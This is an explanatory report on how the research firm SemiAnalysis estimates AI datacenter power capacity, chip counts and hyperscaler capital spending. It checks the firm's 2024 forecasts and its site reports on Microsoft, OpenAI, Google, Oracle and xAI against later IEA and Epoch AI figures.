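# SemiAnalysis's tracking of frontier AI clusters, datacenter power and capital spending, 2023 to 2025

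## What does SemiAnalysis's datacenter model measure, and how does it reach a number?

SemiAnalysis is a research firm that covers semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Its founder, chief executive and chief analyst, Dylan Patel, has built it up from a solo venture since 2020, according to the firm's biography page, *Dylan Patel*. Jordan Nanos, a staff member, told a software conference in *From Fab To Token* that the firm had more than 85 staff and 280,000 newsletter subscribers by 2026. AI companies publish little about how many chips they own or how much power their datacenters can supply, so much of what outsiders know about either comes from estimates like SemiAnalysis's.

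The newsletter is the part of the business the public sees, but it brings in only a small part of the income. Nanos described the core product as research on one subject at a time (datacenters, chips, chipmaking equipment), which investors and industry companies buy as a stream of notes, charts and financial models. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor*, a profile on an investing site, put the firm's expected revenue for 2026 above $100 million, compared with $20 million a year earlier.

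One of these products is the Datacenter Industry Model, a dataset of current and forecast power capacity at each site. The sales page, SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, lists coverage of more than 6,000 facilities and 200 companies, from 2017 to 2032. Buyers get an Excel workbook, a dashboard, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts. A newsletter subscription does not include the model. Buyers include chip and equipment makers, investors and the hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Google that run datacenters on the largest scale), which use it to watch each other. The firm has published an outline of its method, some worked examples and a few world totals, but clients pay for capacity figures by building, operator and quarter.

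### From chips to buildings

SemiAnalysis studied chip supply before it turned to datacenters. In July 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) attributed the shortage of the H100, then Nvidia's best AI chip, mainly to limited capacity for CoWoS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's technique for mounting a processor beside stacks of fast memory on a single slab of silicon. Memory supply was a smaller constraint. TSMC could make enough of the processors themselves, because a slump in phone and PC sales had left it with spare production lines and Nvidia had ordered wafers well ahead of need. The article expected the H100 to stay sold out until early 2024. Later that month, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) predicted that GPU shortages would last through the second quarter of 2024. The explanation was free to read, but the analysis of each customer's demand was only for subscribers.

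In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, Patel and Nishball (2023) divided the industry by chip holdings into the "GPU-rich", a handful of firms with 20,000 or more top Nvidia chips, and the "GPU-poor". They called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world because of the TPUs it designs for itself. They deliberately tilted the comparison against Google by assuming that OpenAI's stock of GPUs would quadruple over two years while counting only one new type of TPU for Google. Non-subscribers could see the ranking and the assumptions, but not the chart with the quarterly numbers.

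In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, published in March 2024, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) expected chip production to improve that year and datacenters to be the main limit. Most colocation datacenters, which rent space and power to other companies, could supply about 12 kilowatts (kW) to a rack, and a single server with eight H100s needs 10.2 kW. Some operators were leaving whole rows of floor space empty so that the remaining racks could have double the power. The firm measures datacenters in megawatts because electrical capacity was scarce, while floor space made up only about a tenth of colocation costs.

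### Two power terms

The megawatt figures are nearly always for *critical IT power*, which Patel and colleagues define as the electrical capacity available on the datacenter floor to servers, storage and networking equipment. This excludes cooling, power delivery losses and everything else the building needs. Critical IT power is a maximum, and the power a site draws from the grid at a given moment depends on two further numbers.

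Datacenter equipment seldom runs at its full rating around the clock. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts utilization at 50 to 60% for ordinary cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is all the power entering the datacenter divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.0, every watt would reach the IT equipment. The article gives 1.5 to 1.6 as typical for enterprise colocation, below 1.4 for most hyperscale sites and below 1.3 as the target for most new AI sites. It also calls PUE a very flawed metric because fans inside a server count as IT equipment, so a site can improve its score by moving cooling work into the servers.

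So:

average grid draw = critical IT power × utilization × PUE

A 100 MW datacenter could draw 75 MW on average if it runs cloud software and 100 MW or more if it trains AI models. Much of the confusion in public arguments about datacenter power comes from comparing capacity in gigawatts with annual consumption in terawatt-hours (TWh) without adjusting for average draw.

### The supply side: following a site

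The model has two halves, and the first is a count of buildings. SemiAnalysis describes five stages in the life of a site, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. Someone assembles the land and applies for zoning and permits, which leaves a trail in county records.
2. Builders break ground. Software that compares successive satellite images picks up grading, foundations and steel.
3. The shell goes up. Rooflines, the yard of backup generators and the size of the cooling plant give away the design capacity.
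4. The site gets power. Substations and transformers appear, and utility filings and freedom-of-information requests supply figures.
5. Chips arrive, and the analysts check the site against estimated chip shipments.

The third stage infers a site's computing power from its cooling equipment and generators. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so cooling capacity has to match the computers, and cooling equipment sits outdoors where satellites can photograph it. The firm's best-known use of this method is its count of chillers at xAI's Colossus 2. At one Microsoft site, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues could see four generators of a standard 3 MW size beside each data hall. They believed each hall had 9.6 MW of critical IT power, and the five-hall building 48 MW. Their estimate is at least consistent with the generator count, since 12 MW of generators would support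 9.6 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.25.

Imagery also revealed a delay in a more recent case. DataOne, a developer new to the United States, was building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius and had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that images from September 2025 showed enough chillers on the roof for 25 MW. Workers were still installing the second batch on December 15, so only roughly 25 MW was running.

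Documents can reveal as much as images. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be delivered to its customer in the first half of 2027. By then, Knuhtsen and colleagues had read the state's letters about the campus's gas turbines, the withdrawal of the turbine applications in favour of fuel cells, and federal filings on the single pipeline that would have to supply those cells. Their base case for first power was 2029. They first warned clients in a March note, sent more in May, and published the public article in June.

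The near-term forecast includes only some announced projects, because announcing a datacenter is easy. By mid-2026, developers had requested more than a terawatt of grid connections in the US, most of it speculative. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest phase once it has at least two, preferably all three, of secured land, a defined source of power and approved permits. They place earlier-stage projects in 2028 or later. This is a judgment about probability, and a different judgment would change the totals considerably. The firm also keeps part of its method private, mentioning only custom satellite captures, site visits and software that monitors thousands of local government and utility portals.

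Coverage used to be narrower. In March 2024 the site-by-site work covered about 3,500 datacenters, all in North America. For the early world figures, Patel and colleagues took totals for other regions from another company, Structure Research, and added individual projects that they followed themselves.

### The demand side: counting chips

A photograph of a roof can show how much electrical load a building could support, but not whether the racks inside are full. The other half of the model starts from the chips. The analysts estimate how many accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) each manufacturer will ship and who will receive them, then multiply by the power each one needs. The shipment estimates are based on the 2023 supply-chain work, because TSMC's quarterly packaging capacity limits how many chips can reach a datacenter.

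Comparing the two halves shows which companies will run short of power. If a company's expected chips need more megawatts than its sites will have, it must lease more space, delay the chips or leave them uninstalled. In an older version of the sales page, SemiAnalysis warned that "certain hyperscalers will be massively short power" but did not name them. The comparison can also show a shortage of chips. By 2026 the firm was describing chips as the tighter constraint again, and Nanos showed a forecast in which datacenters would be standing empty at the end of 2028 for lack of chips.

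The check is meaningful because permits and packaging lines are separate sources of evidence. It is weaker for a single company, because manufacturers do not publish full customer lists. The division of chips among buyers is therefore itself an estimate, and an analyst's existing view of a company's buildings may well influence it.

### From one chip to a power bill

Everything on the demand side scales with the power each chip needs, and Patel and colleagues published how they calculate it for the H100. The chip is rated at 700 watts (W). It shares a server with seven others, and the server's processors, memory, network cards and switches add about 575 W per GPU, bringing the figure to 1,275 W. The cluster's storage, management servers and additional network switches raise it to 1,389 W per GPU, almost double the chip's rating.

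Their example is a cluster of 20,480 H100s:

- 20,480 × 1,389 W = 28.4 MW of critical IT power
- 28.4 MW × 80% utilization = 22.8 MW in actual use by the equipment
- 22.8 MW × a PUE of 1.25 = 28.4 MW from the grid, on average
- 28.4 MW × 8,760 hours = about 249,000 megawatt-hours a year
- at $0.083 per kilowatt-hour, $20.7 million a year

The first and third results match only because 0.8 × 1.25 happens to equal 1. With these assumptions, a gigawatt of AI capacity uses an average of one gigawatt of grid power, or 8.76 TWh a year, which makes it easy to confuse capacity with average grid power.

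The per-chip figure is approximate. Seven months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave about 25.9 MW for a cluster of almost the same size, about 9% less. This is probably because the 1,389 W figure comes from Nvidia's reference design, which the March article describes as somewhat overprovisioned compared with what many buyers install. An error of about 10% is small compared with the uncertainty about how many chips a company has.

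In June 2024 the firm applied the same reasoning to the size of cluster that the leading labs were racing to build. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW of critical IT power and more than $4 billion of servers. It would use 1.59 TWh a year, at a cost of $123.9 million. No single datacenter building could then supply 150 MW to a new cluster, so "a 100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant several buildings on one campus.

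The 1.59 TWh figure must include building overhead, although the article puts it beside the 150 MW. Equipment drawing 150 MW all year would use 1.31 TWh. To use 1.59 TWh, a site has to average about 182 MW, which is 21% more than the computers' maximum draw. Full utilization with a PUE of 1.21 would produce that average, and so would 80% utilization with a PUE of about 1.5. The March assumptions would have given 1.31 TWh. The firm's two best-known worked examples therefore rest on different assumptions, and a reader who combines the energy figure from one with the capacity from the other will be off by a fifth.

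A year's electricity costs about 3% as much as the servers. A company that can afford such a cluster will worry far more about whether it can get 150 MW in one place than about the price of electricity.

### The March 2024 forecast

Patel and colleagues added up all the chips to forecast worldwide demand for critical IT power, which is the power that chips and servers need. They expected it to rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, with about 40 GW of that for AI. Annual growth would increase from 12–15% to 25%. They attributed 90% of the increase in demand to AI (which would be 42 GW, so the published figures are rounded). They expected datacenters to use 4.5% of the world's electricity generation by 2030. They also warned that actual construction would go less smoothly than the forecast and that a power crunch was coming.

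They compared this with two kinds of rival forecast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected in early 2024 that AI datacenters would use 90 TWh in 2026, which is about 10 GW, or 7.3 million H100s, at the conversion rate above. Patel and colleagues counted chips and found this forecast too low. By the end of 2024, Nvidia alone would have shipped the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s, and AI demand would pass 10 GW by early 2025.

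The forecasts that SemiAnalysis thought too high were based on internet traffic. They multiplied expected traffic growth by the energy needed per unit of traffic, then subtracted a guess at efficiency gains. Each term is hard to estimate, and the errors compound over a decade. One worst-case forecast from before the AI boom projected that datacenters would use 7,933 TWh in 2030, or 24% of world electricity generation.

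The firm has turned out right on both counts. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) puts all datacenter consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030. The old worst case is more than eight times that 2030 figure. Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, reports an IEA projection of about 465 TWh for AI-focused datacenters in 2030. The IEA expects their use to triple from 2025, which implies roughly 155 TWh in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of slides by an IEA analyst (Kauf, 2026), allows a second estimate: if AI sites triple, conventional ones grow by 40% and the total goes from 485 to 950 TWh, AI sites used about 170 TWh in 2025. Either estimate puts AI consumption far past 90 TWh a year early. The IEA also says that AI-focused consumption rose by 50% in 2025, so it had probably passed 90 TWh in 2024. However, "AI-focused datacenter"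 may not cover quite the same sites in the IEA's 2024 and 2026 work.

It is harder to tell whether the firm's own numbers were right. Consumption of 155 to 170 TWh in 2025 means AI drew 18 to 19 GW on average, and another year of 50% growth would raise that to between 27 and 29 GW in 2026. Capacity at the end of a year of fast growth is well above the year's average, and some chips will have shipped without yet running, so the firm's figure of 40 GW for AI looks somewhat high but not wildly so.

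The forecast of 96 GW in total for 2026 looks weaker. If 40 GW of AI capacity ran at 80% utilization with a PUE of 1.25, and the other 56 GW ran at cloud utilization with a PUE of 1.4 to 1.55, datacenters would use roughly 700 to 800 TWh a year. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 485 TWh, and another year of growth at 2025's rate of 17% would bring it to about 570 TWh in 2026. Part of the gap may be equipment that runs less than the firm assumes, and the comparison also sets capacity at the end of the year against average use over the year. But a later article from the firm also suggests that the forecast was too high. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts 50 GW of new capacity in 2027 and likens it to the whole world market built up through 2024. If the world had about 50 GW at the end of 2024, capacity had barely grown from the 49 GW given for 2023, whereas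 steady growth towards 96 GW would have brought it to 61 GW. The two articles may not count the same things, since one starts from chips and the other from buildings. On balance, the firm seems to have been right about the direction and roughly right about AI capacity, but to have expected the total to arrive sooner than it did.

Of SemiAnalysis's forecasts, the one for 2030 is furthest from official expectations. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives an IEA projection that the world will consume 33,600 TWh of electricity that year. SemiAnalysis's 4.5% share would be about 1,500 TWh, while the IEA expects datacenters to use 950 TWh, or close to 3%. Part of the difference is one of definition, since power stations must generate more electricity than customers consume. But the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* had already put generation for datacenters at just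 over 1,000 TWh in 2030, which is still a third lower. Even the high case that the IEA published in 2025 reached only about 4.4%, and not until 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

The IEA's forecast for AI was far too low once before, so its central case isn't definitive. But it kept to that case in 2026 on the grounds that shortages of grid connections, turbines and memory chips limit how fast anyone can build. SemiAnalysis was making a similar argument in 2024. The firm has since lowered its own forecast, if a third party's account of a client-only update is accurate. 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, reports that in November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of AI power demand by a third, and that 60% of the reduction for 2030 came from expecting future chips to need fewer watts than it had assumed.

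## What did it report about Microsoft, OpenAI and Google?

SemiAnalysis's world totals add up estimates for individual companies and sites, some of which it has published. Its public articles on Microsoft cover sites ranging from two rooms in Iowa to campuses planned at more than 2 GW. They also describe how Microsoft stopped leasing datacenters in 2024, which the firm says it told clients two months before Wall Street noticed.

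### The clusters Microsoft built for OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $10 billion in January 2023, and it also supplied OpenAI's computers. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) traced those computers through three steps.

The first major training cluster was in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. It had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. The campus is fairly large, but SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI used only two data halls in one building, or about 19 MW at Microsoft's standard 9.6 MW per hall.

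At the second cluster, in Arizona, Microsoft finished a building of H100s in 2023, then added one for H200s (an updated H100) in 2024 and two for GB200s in 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues put the total at about 130,000 GPUs.

Microsoft calls the next design Fairwater. Each Fairwater has a 48 MW building for storage and ordinary processors, and a two-storey GPU building with about 300 MW and more than 150,000 GB200 GPUs. The GPU building alone holds more GPUs than the whole Arizona cluster and has about 16 times the power of the Iowa cluster. Microsoft put the first Fairwater in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the developer QTS built a sister site in Atlanta. SemiAnalysis also found a site plan for a later phase in Wisconsin that appears to show two buildings of more than 600 MW each, which would help take the campus past 2 GW.

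*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, gives an estimate of 369 MW for the site's first building, operational since April 2026. That is 6% above SemiAnalysis's figure if Epoch's "Building 1" includes the storage building, and 23% above if it doesn't. The two organisations use similar kinds of evidence (satellite images and public filings), so they could share an error.

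Microsoft does not publish enough to determine how many racks its Atlanta site holds. When Dylan Patel toured the site in late 2025, he asked Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, how many racks one section of the building held and how many sections there were. Guthrie declined to answer either question.

### Google's lead in September 2024

A year earlier, SemiAnalysis had judged Google to be well ahead. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, estimated that Google had already installed more than 1 GW of liquid-cooled TPUs, while most companies were only beginning to use liquid cooling. Microsoft's largest training cluster was air-cooled and had about 35% less computing capacity per building than Google's, though the buildings had similar floor areas.

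Google also had campuses close together. The western part of its Council Bluffs site in Iowa had nearly 300 MW, and with the Papillion campus near Omaha, Nebraska, the total exceeded 500 MW in 2023. Patel and colleagues forecast that four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026, and that three more around Columbus, Ohio, would reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. All of this was in the free part of the article, but the site-by-site account of how OpenAI and Microsoft planned to catch up was for subscribers.

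The article also compared how much electricity each company loses on the way to its chips. Because PUE counts server fans as computing, it understates the losses at an air-cooled site. Patel and colleagues put those fans at 15% or more of the power of an air-cooled H100 server, and below 5% for a liquid-cooled one. Microsoft's published PUE was 1.223 and Google's was 1.1. Dividing each by the share of server power left after the fans gives:

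- Microsoft: 1.223 ÷ 0.85 = 1.44
- Google: 1.1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.16

To get 100 MW to the chips, Microsoft would have had to buy about 144 MW and Google about 116 MW. SemiAnalysis estimates that fans account for about half of Microsoft's extra 44 MW.

The gap was also specific to one location and one generation of equipment. Microsoft kept its Arizona desert site reasonably efficient by evaporating 2.24 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, against a company average of 0.49. After bad publicity, it switched the next buildings there to chillers that use less water but more electricity. The campuses Microsoft and OpenAI had under construction elsewhere were liquid-cooled, so the comparison is of little use for judging Fairwater.

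Both companies wanted to train single models across several campuses because no one site could get enough power soon enough. The largest clusters had 100,000 GPUs in 2024, and companies were planning 300,000 or more for 2025. Permits, construction and grid connections all limited how fast one campus could grow. Distance makes training harder because of how the work is usually divided. Many copies of a model each process a different batch of data, and they must all combine their results before any can continue, so one chip that runs 10% slow delays the whole run by 10%. A signal takes at least 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, a long delay to add to every step. Patel and colleagues expected the labs to combine results often within a campus, less often between neighbouring campuses and least often between regions. They thought bandwidth would be a smaller problem. At 5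 petabits per second, which they considered achievable between sites in one region, sending the 400 terabytes of weights in a 100-trillion-parameter model would take 0.64 seconds.

### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

The Iowa and Nebraska forecast held up. Epoch AI's campus pages put *Google Council Bluffs (East)* (2026), *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Google Papillion* (2026) at 237 MW each by July 2026, and *Google Lincoln* (2026) at 141 MW. The four total 852 MW, or about 1.15 GW with the older western buildings at Council Bluffs. Patel and colleagues also expected Lincoln to become Google's largest individual site, but so far it is the smallest of the four.

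It is less clear whether Google's Ohio campuses reached the forecast 1 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* (2026) lists 333 MW at that date, and *Google Columbus* (2026) lists 216 MW. *Google Lancaster* (2026) lists 137 MW in 2026, so the three campuses had at most 686 MW at the end of 2025. However, a SemiAnalysis ranking from around the start of 2026, reported in Data Center Richness' newsletter article *Data Centers 2026*, put Google's Columbus sites above 1 GW, with only about 500 MW of that for AI. The 2024 article had presented the Ohio gigawatt as part of Google's TPU footprint. The forecast was probably about right for all of Google's computing in the area and much too high for AI.

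Patel and colleagues also predicted that Microsoft and OpenAI would be "first to a multi-GW computing system". They gave no date, and the prediction had not clearly come true by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks an Amazon site for Anthropic first, at 1,037 MW.

The prediction was about linked campuses, so they are a fairer test. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network between the Fairwater sites. Epoch AI's estimates for Atlanta (636 MW) and Wisconsin (369 MW) add up to about 1 GW. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW, but it belongs to Oracle's cloud, not Microsoft's. Google's seven campuses in the two regions total about 1.6 GW, or more with the older buildings included. If Google can train across both regions, which the article described as possible, it is closer to 2 GW than Microsoft is.

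These comparisons are not very reliable to the nearest hundred megawatts, because Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Microsoft stops leasing

Microsoft was not further ahead partly because it had stopped signing leases about two months before SemiAnalysis made the prediction. Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, estimate that Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased datacenter capacity from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. In the third quarter of 2023 alone, it leased nearly as much as the whole North American market had in 2022. By June 2024 it had more leased capacity not yet in service than the four other major hyperscalers combined. It had also signed letters of intent, which reserve a site without committing the tenant, and these kept competitors away from sites that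 Microsoft might never use.

New leasing froze after the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis says it told Datacenter Model clients on 17 December 2024 that Microsoft had left several leasing deals. That note isn't public, so the date relies on the firm's own account. Some indirect support comes from the free introduction to *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025), published on 23 January 2025. It told readers that subscribers would get an explanation of "the crisis" at Microsoft, but did not mention leases.

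The news reached the wider market on 24 February 2025. Fortune's *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (2025) covered a report from the investment bank TD Cowen that Microsoft had voided leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" and might be building more than it needed. A month later TD Cowen raised the figure to 2 GW across the US and Europe, including deferrals, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025). Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* includes Microsoft's reply that it might "strategically pace or adjust" in some areas, and that its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year was on track. The article adds that Google was taking over the abandoned capacity abroad, and Meta in the US.

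In their April 2025 article, Patel and colleagues argued that investors were worrying about Microsoft's leasing when the sites it was building for itself mattered more. They said the 2 GW consisted of letters of intent, and that Microsoft had walked away from well over 2 GW of those. It still had about 5 GW under binding leases, due to open between 2025 and 2028, so the leasing freeze would affect only 2027 and later. Among the sites Microsoft was building for itself, the analysts found that it had frozen 1.5 GW of projects due in 2025 and 2026. Photographs showed some groundwork continuing but no building shells going up, at sites that, according to their research, already had power and permits. They inferred that Microsoft was slowing down on purpose.

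Microsoft confirmed part of this. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had paused early work on the second phase at Mount Pleasant while it considered how "recent changes in technology" might affect its designs, as Redmond Magazine's *Digging Into Microsoft's Pause on Datacenter Expansion* reports. It also halted early-stage projects in Ohio.

In November 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that Microsoft had paused more than 3.5 GW of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028. They published pictures of about 950 MW of it and kept the rest for clients. The earlier 1.5 GW figure covered only self-built projects due by the end of 2026, so the new figure doesn't replace it. The 3.5 GW also looks like the top of a range. In a podcast interview that month, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Patel told Microsoft's chief executive that SemiAnalysis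 had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW, a reduction of 2.5 to 3.5 GW.

Nadella did not dispute the numbers, and he said that he follows the firm's tracking of Microsoft and its competitors. He acknowledged the pause and defended it on several grounds:

- Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company", with one customer dominating its business.
- Each Nvidia generation needs different power and cooling, so gigawatts built for one generation might suit the next one badly.
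- Data laws and customer needs required capacity in Europe, India and elsewhere, and a giant site in Texas could not provide that.

Some physical evidence supports the point about chip generations. Epoch's images from May 2026 show that Microsoft had regraded the paused part of the Wisconsin campus for a new nine-building layout.

Patel replied that Microsoft could have built the capacity and used it for its own products. He also asked why, if the pause was right, Microsoft had spent the previous weeks renting GPUs from neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nadella said renting made sense once Microsoft could see the demand. That is reasonable, but it also means Microsoft had not foreseen the demand when it stopped building. Ontiveros and colleagues call neocloud rental Microsoft's worst option, because Microsoft has to pay another company's margin before it earns its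 own.

### OpenAI turns to Oracle

Early in 2024 there were rumours that Microsoft would build OpenAI a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. SemiAnalysis believes Microsoft meant to put it in Wisconsin, but OpenAI did not wait and gave the contract to Oracle instead, for a site in Abilene.

Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) worked out the terms of Oracle's deals with Crusoe and OpenAI in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*. Oracle signed a 15-year lease with Crusoe, a cryptocurrency miner that had never built a datacenter on this scale. The first contract, in mid-2024, covered about 220 MW, and an expansion in early 2025 added about 660 MW, for $15–20 billion in total. OpenAI, whose annualised revenue was then around $2 billion, agreed to buy all the computing from the campus on five-year contracts costing close to $10 billion a year. Oracle therefore took the risk that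 OpenAI could not pay, and that nobody would want the site for the ten years left on the lease after OpenAI's contracts ended.

Speed seems to have been the deciding factor. Crusoe broke ground in Abilene in May or June 2024, and Oracle was delivering GB200 racks there a year later, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe energizes Abilene data center online with Oracle and NVIDIA GB200 racks*. Microsoft began clearing land in Wisconsin in July 2023 and opened the first building in April 2026. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it had finished early, but its planned schedule was still much slower than Oracle's.

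The firm also distinguished the announced Stargate venture from the capacity under contract. When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion joint venture, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that only the first phase was certain. In June, Ontiveros and colleagues added that, as far as they knew, the venture "doesn't really exist", but that there were contracts for about 880 MW at Abilene. Epoch's estimate of 824 MW at Abilene in November 2026 is within 7% of that figure.

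By late 2025 Oracle had signed more than $420 billion of contracts with OpenAI. SemiAnalysis estimated that they would bring in about $150 billion of gross profit over five years, or $30 billion a year, and described this as business that Microsoft had given up. In its November article, SemiAnalysis wrote that the business would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by over 18%, but $30 billion is only about 15% of $194 billion. SemiAnalysis also gave Microsoft's side of the argument, which was that OpenAI would have grown to nearly half of the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, at a lower return on capital than Microsoft usually earns.

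Microsoft then began expanding again. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, which SemiAnalysis converts to about 7 GW. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) counts more than 10 GW that Microsoft contracted between January and early August 2026, worth about $300 billion. This total isn't comparable with the earlier leasing figures because it combines leases, neocloud contracts, construction starts and large power purchases. It could also count the same capacity twice, once as a power contract and once as the site it supplies. Some of the new capacity may be at Abilene. *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, from the critical commentator's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reports that Microsoft agreed in March 2026 to lease 700 MW there that was once meant for OpenAI.

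### From a lease to capital spending

Ontiveros and colleagues describe leasing as one of the best leading indicators of capex, the money a company spends on chips, buildings and equipment. A company signs a lease before the developer has finished the building, and often before anyone has ordered the cooling equipment. In April 2025, much of Microsoft's 5 GW of leased capacity had not yet appeared in the order book of Vertiv, a large cooling equipment supplier. Most of the tenant's own capex comes when the building opens and the tenant fills it with servers. At Abilene, this took about a year from the first lease. A company that builds for itself starts spending on the shell straight away and buys the chips later.

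The method worked in Oracle's case. Oracle committed to leasing more than 2 GW of datacenter capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, and in February 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast a steep rise in the company's capital spending. In June, Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, predicted more than $130 billion of new contracts within a year.

The combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by 84%, from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026), although many investors had taken Microsoft's lease cancellations in early 2025 as a sign that AI spending would weaken. Microsoft still had binding leases to fill, and competitors took over the sites it gave up. To forecast capex from leases, an analyst has to know which commitments are binding, when each building opens and who takes over a site that another company drops. TD Cowen had at least some of this information,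 but the headline totals did not include it.

Microsoft's capex can understate how much computing it is adding, because when it rents GPUs from a neocloud, the neocloud buys the chips and records the capex.

Spending plans have kept rising since. Quartz gave a range of $600–700 billion for the four companies in 2026. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, their plans had reached as much as $740 billion by October, including up to $205 billion from Alphabet, Google's parent, and about $170 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft's figure may be lower because it froze projects in 2024 and 2025 and then rented capacity to fill the gap, though the two companies could also be paying different prices for chips. Microsoft's 2026 contracts mostly add capacity in late 2027 and 2028. If leases precede capital spending as SemiAnalysis describes, much of the spending on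 chips for those sites is still to come.

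## What did it report about xAI and Meta?

SemiAnalysis tracked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly through aerial pictures and a turbine supplier's reports to investors. xAI bought empty industrial buildings and filled them with chips within months, which gave analysts much less warning than Microsoft's leases, often signed a year or more before a site opened.

### Colossus 1

xAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1, is in Memphis, Tennessee. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, called it the largest single cluster then in full operation, leaving aside Google's linked campuses. They gave it about 200,000 H100s and H200s, 30,000 GB200s and 300 MW, and wrote that xAI had built it from scratch in 122 days.

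The 122 days cover only the first part of the cluster. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. According to its timeline, Colossus 1 had 100,000 in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and about 280,000 that July. So xAI took about 14 months to reach the size in the article. "From scratch" also overstates what xAI did, since Ontiveros and colleagues later described both Colossus sites as retrofits.

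Other evidence supports the 300 MW figure. Epoch AI estimates 280 MW. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 showing that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150 MW.

### Counting chillers at Colossus 2

On 7 March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis. Less than six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated from the cooling equipment outside how many chips it could hold. They published only the totals, but the steps are easy to reconstruct:

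1. A picture from 22 August showed 119 air-cooled chillers.
2. The analysts put their combined capacity at about 200 MW, or 1.7 MW each. A picture doesn't show this directly, so someone has to identify the chiller model or judge its capacity from its size.
3. Cooling of 200 MW can support about 200 MW of equipment, if few of the chillers are spares.
4. The estimate of 110,000 GB200s implies about 1.8 kW for each GPU, including its share of the other equipment.

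SpaceX, which xAI is now part of, has since confirmed the chip count. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the company's stock-market filing, which lists about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster there.

Such a close match probably involved some luck. Epoch interprets the 210 MW as the power of the GPU servers alone, and estimates 239 MW for all the computing equipment, or about 2.2 kW per GPU. At that rate, 200 MW would support only 92,000 GPUs. If Epoch is right, SemiAnalysis somewhat underestimated both the cooling and the power per GPU, and the errors cancelled out. But even an error of 16% would be small for an estimate made from outside the building.

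The chillers could not show how many chips were inside or whether the chips were running. The analysts' only published evidence of installed chips was a post by Musk showing some racks in July. Their picture showed no substation or turbines at the site. Epoch's image from 8 September shows turbines in Mississippi that workers had not fully connected, and Epoch counts no computing at Colossus 2 until 19 October.

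This affects the article's comparison with Abilene, where Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build what xAI had built in six. With Epoch's October date as the endpoint, xAI took seven and a half months, which is still about twice as fast, though it started with a finished building.

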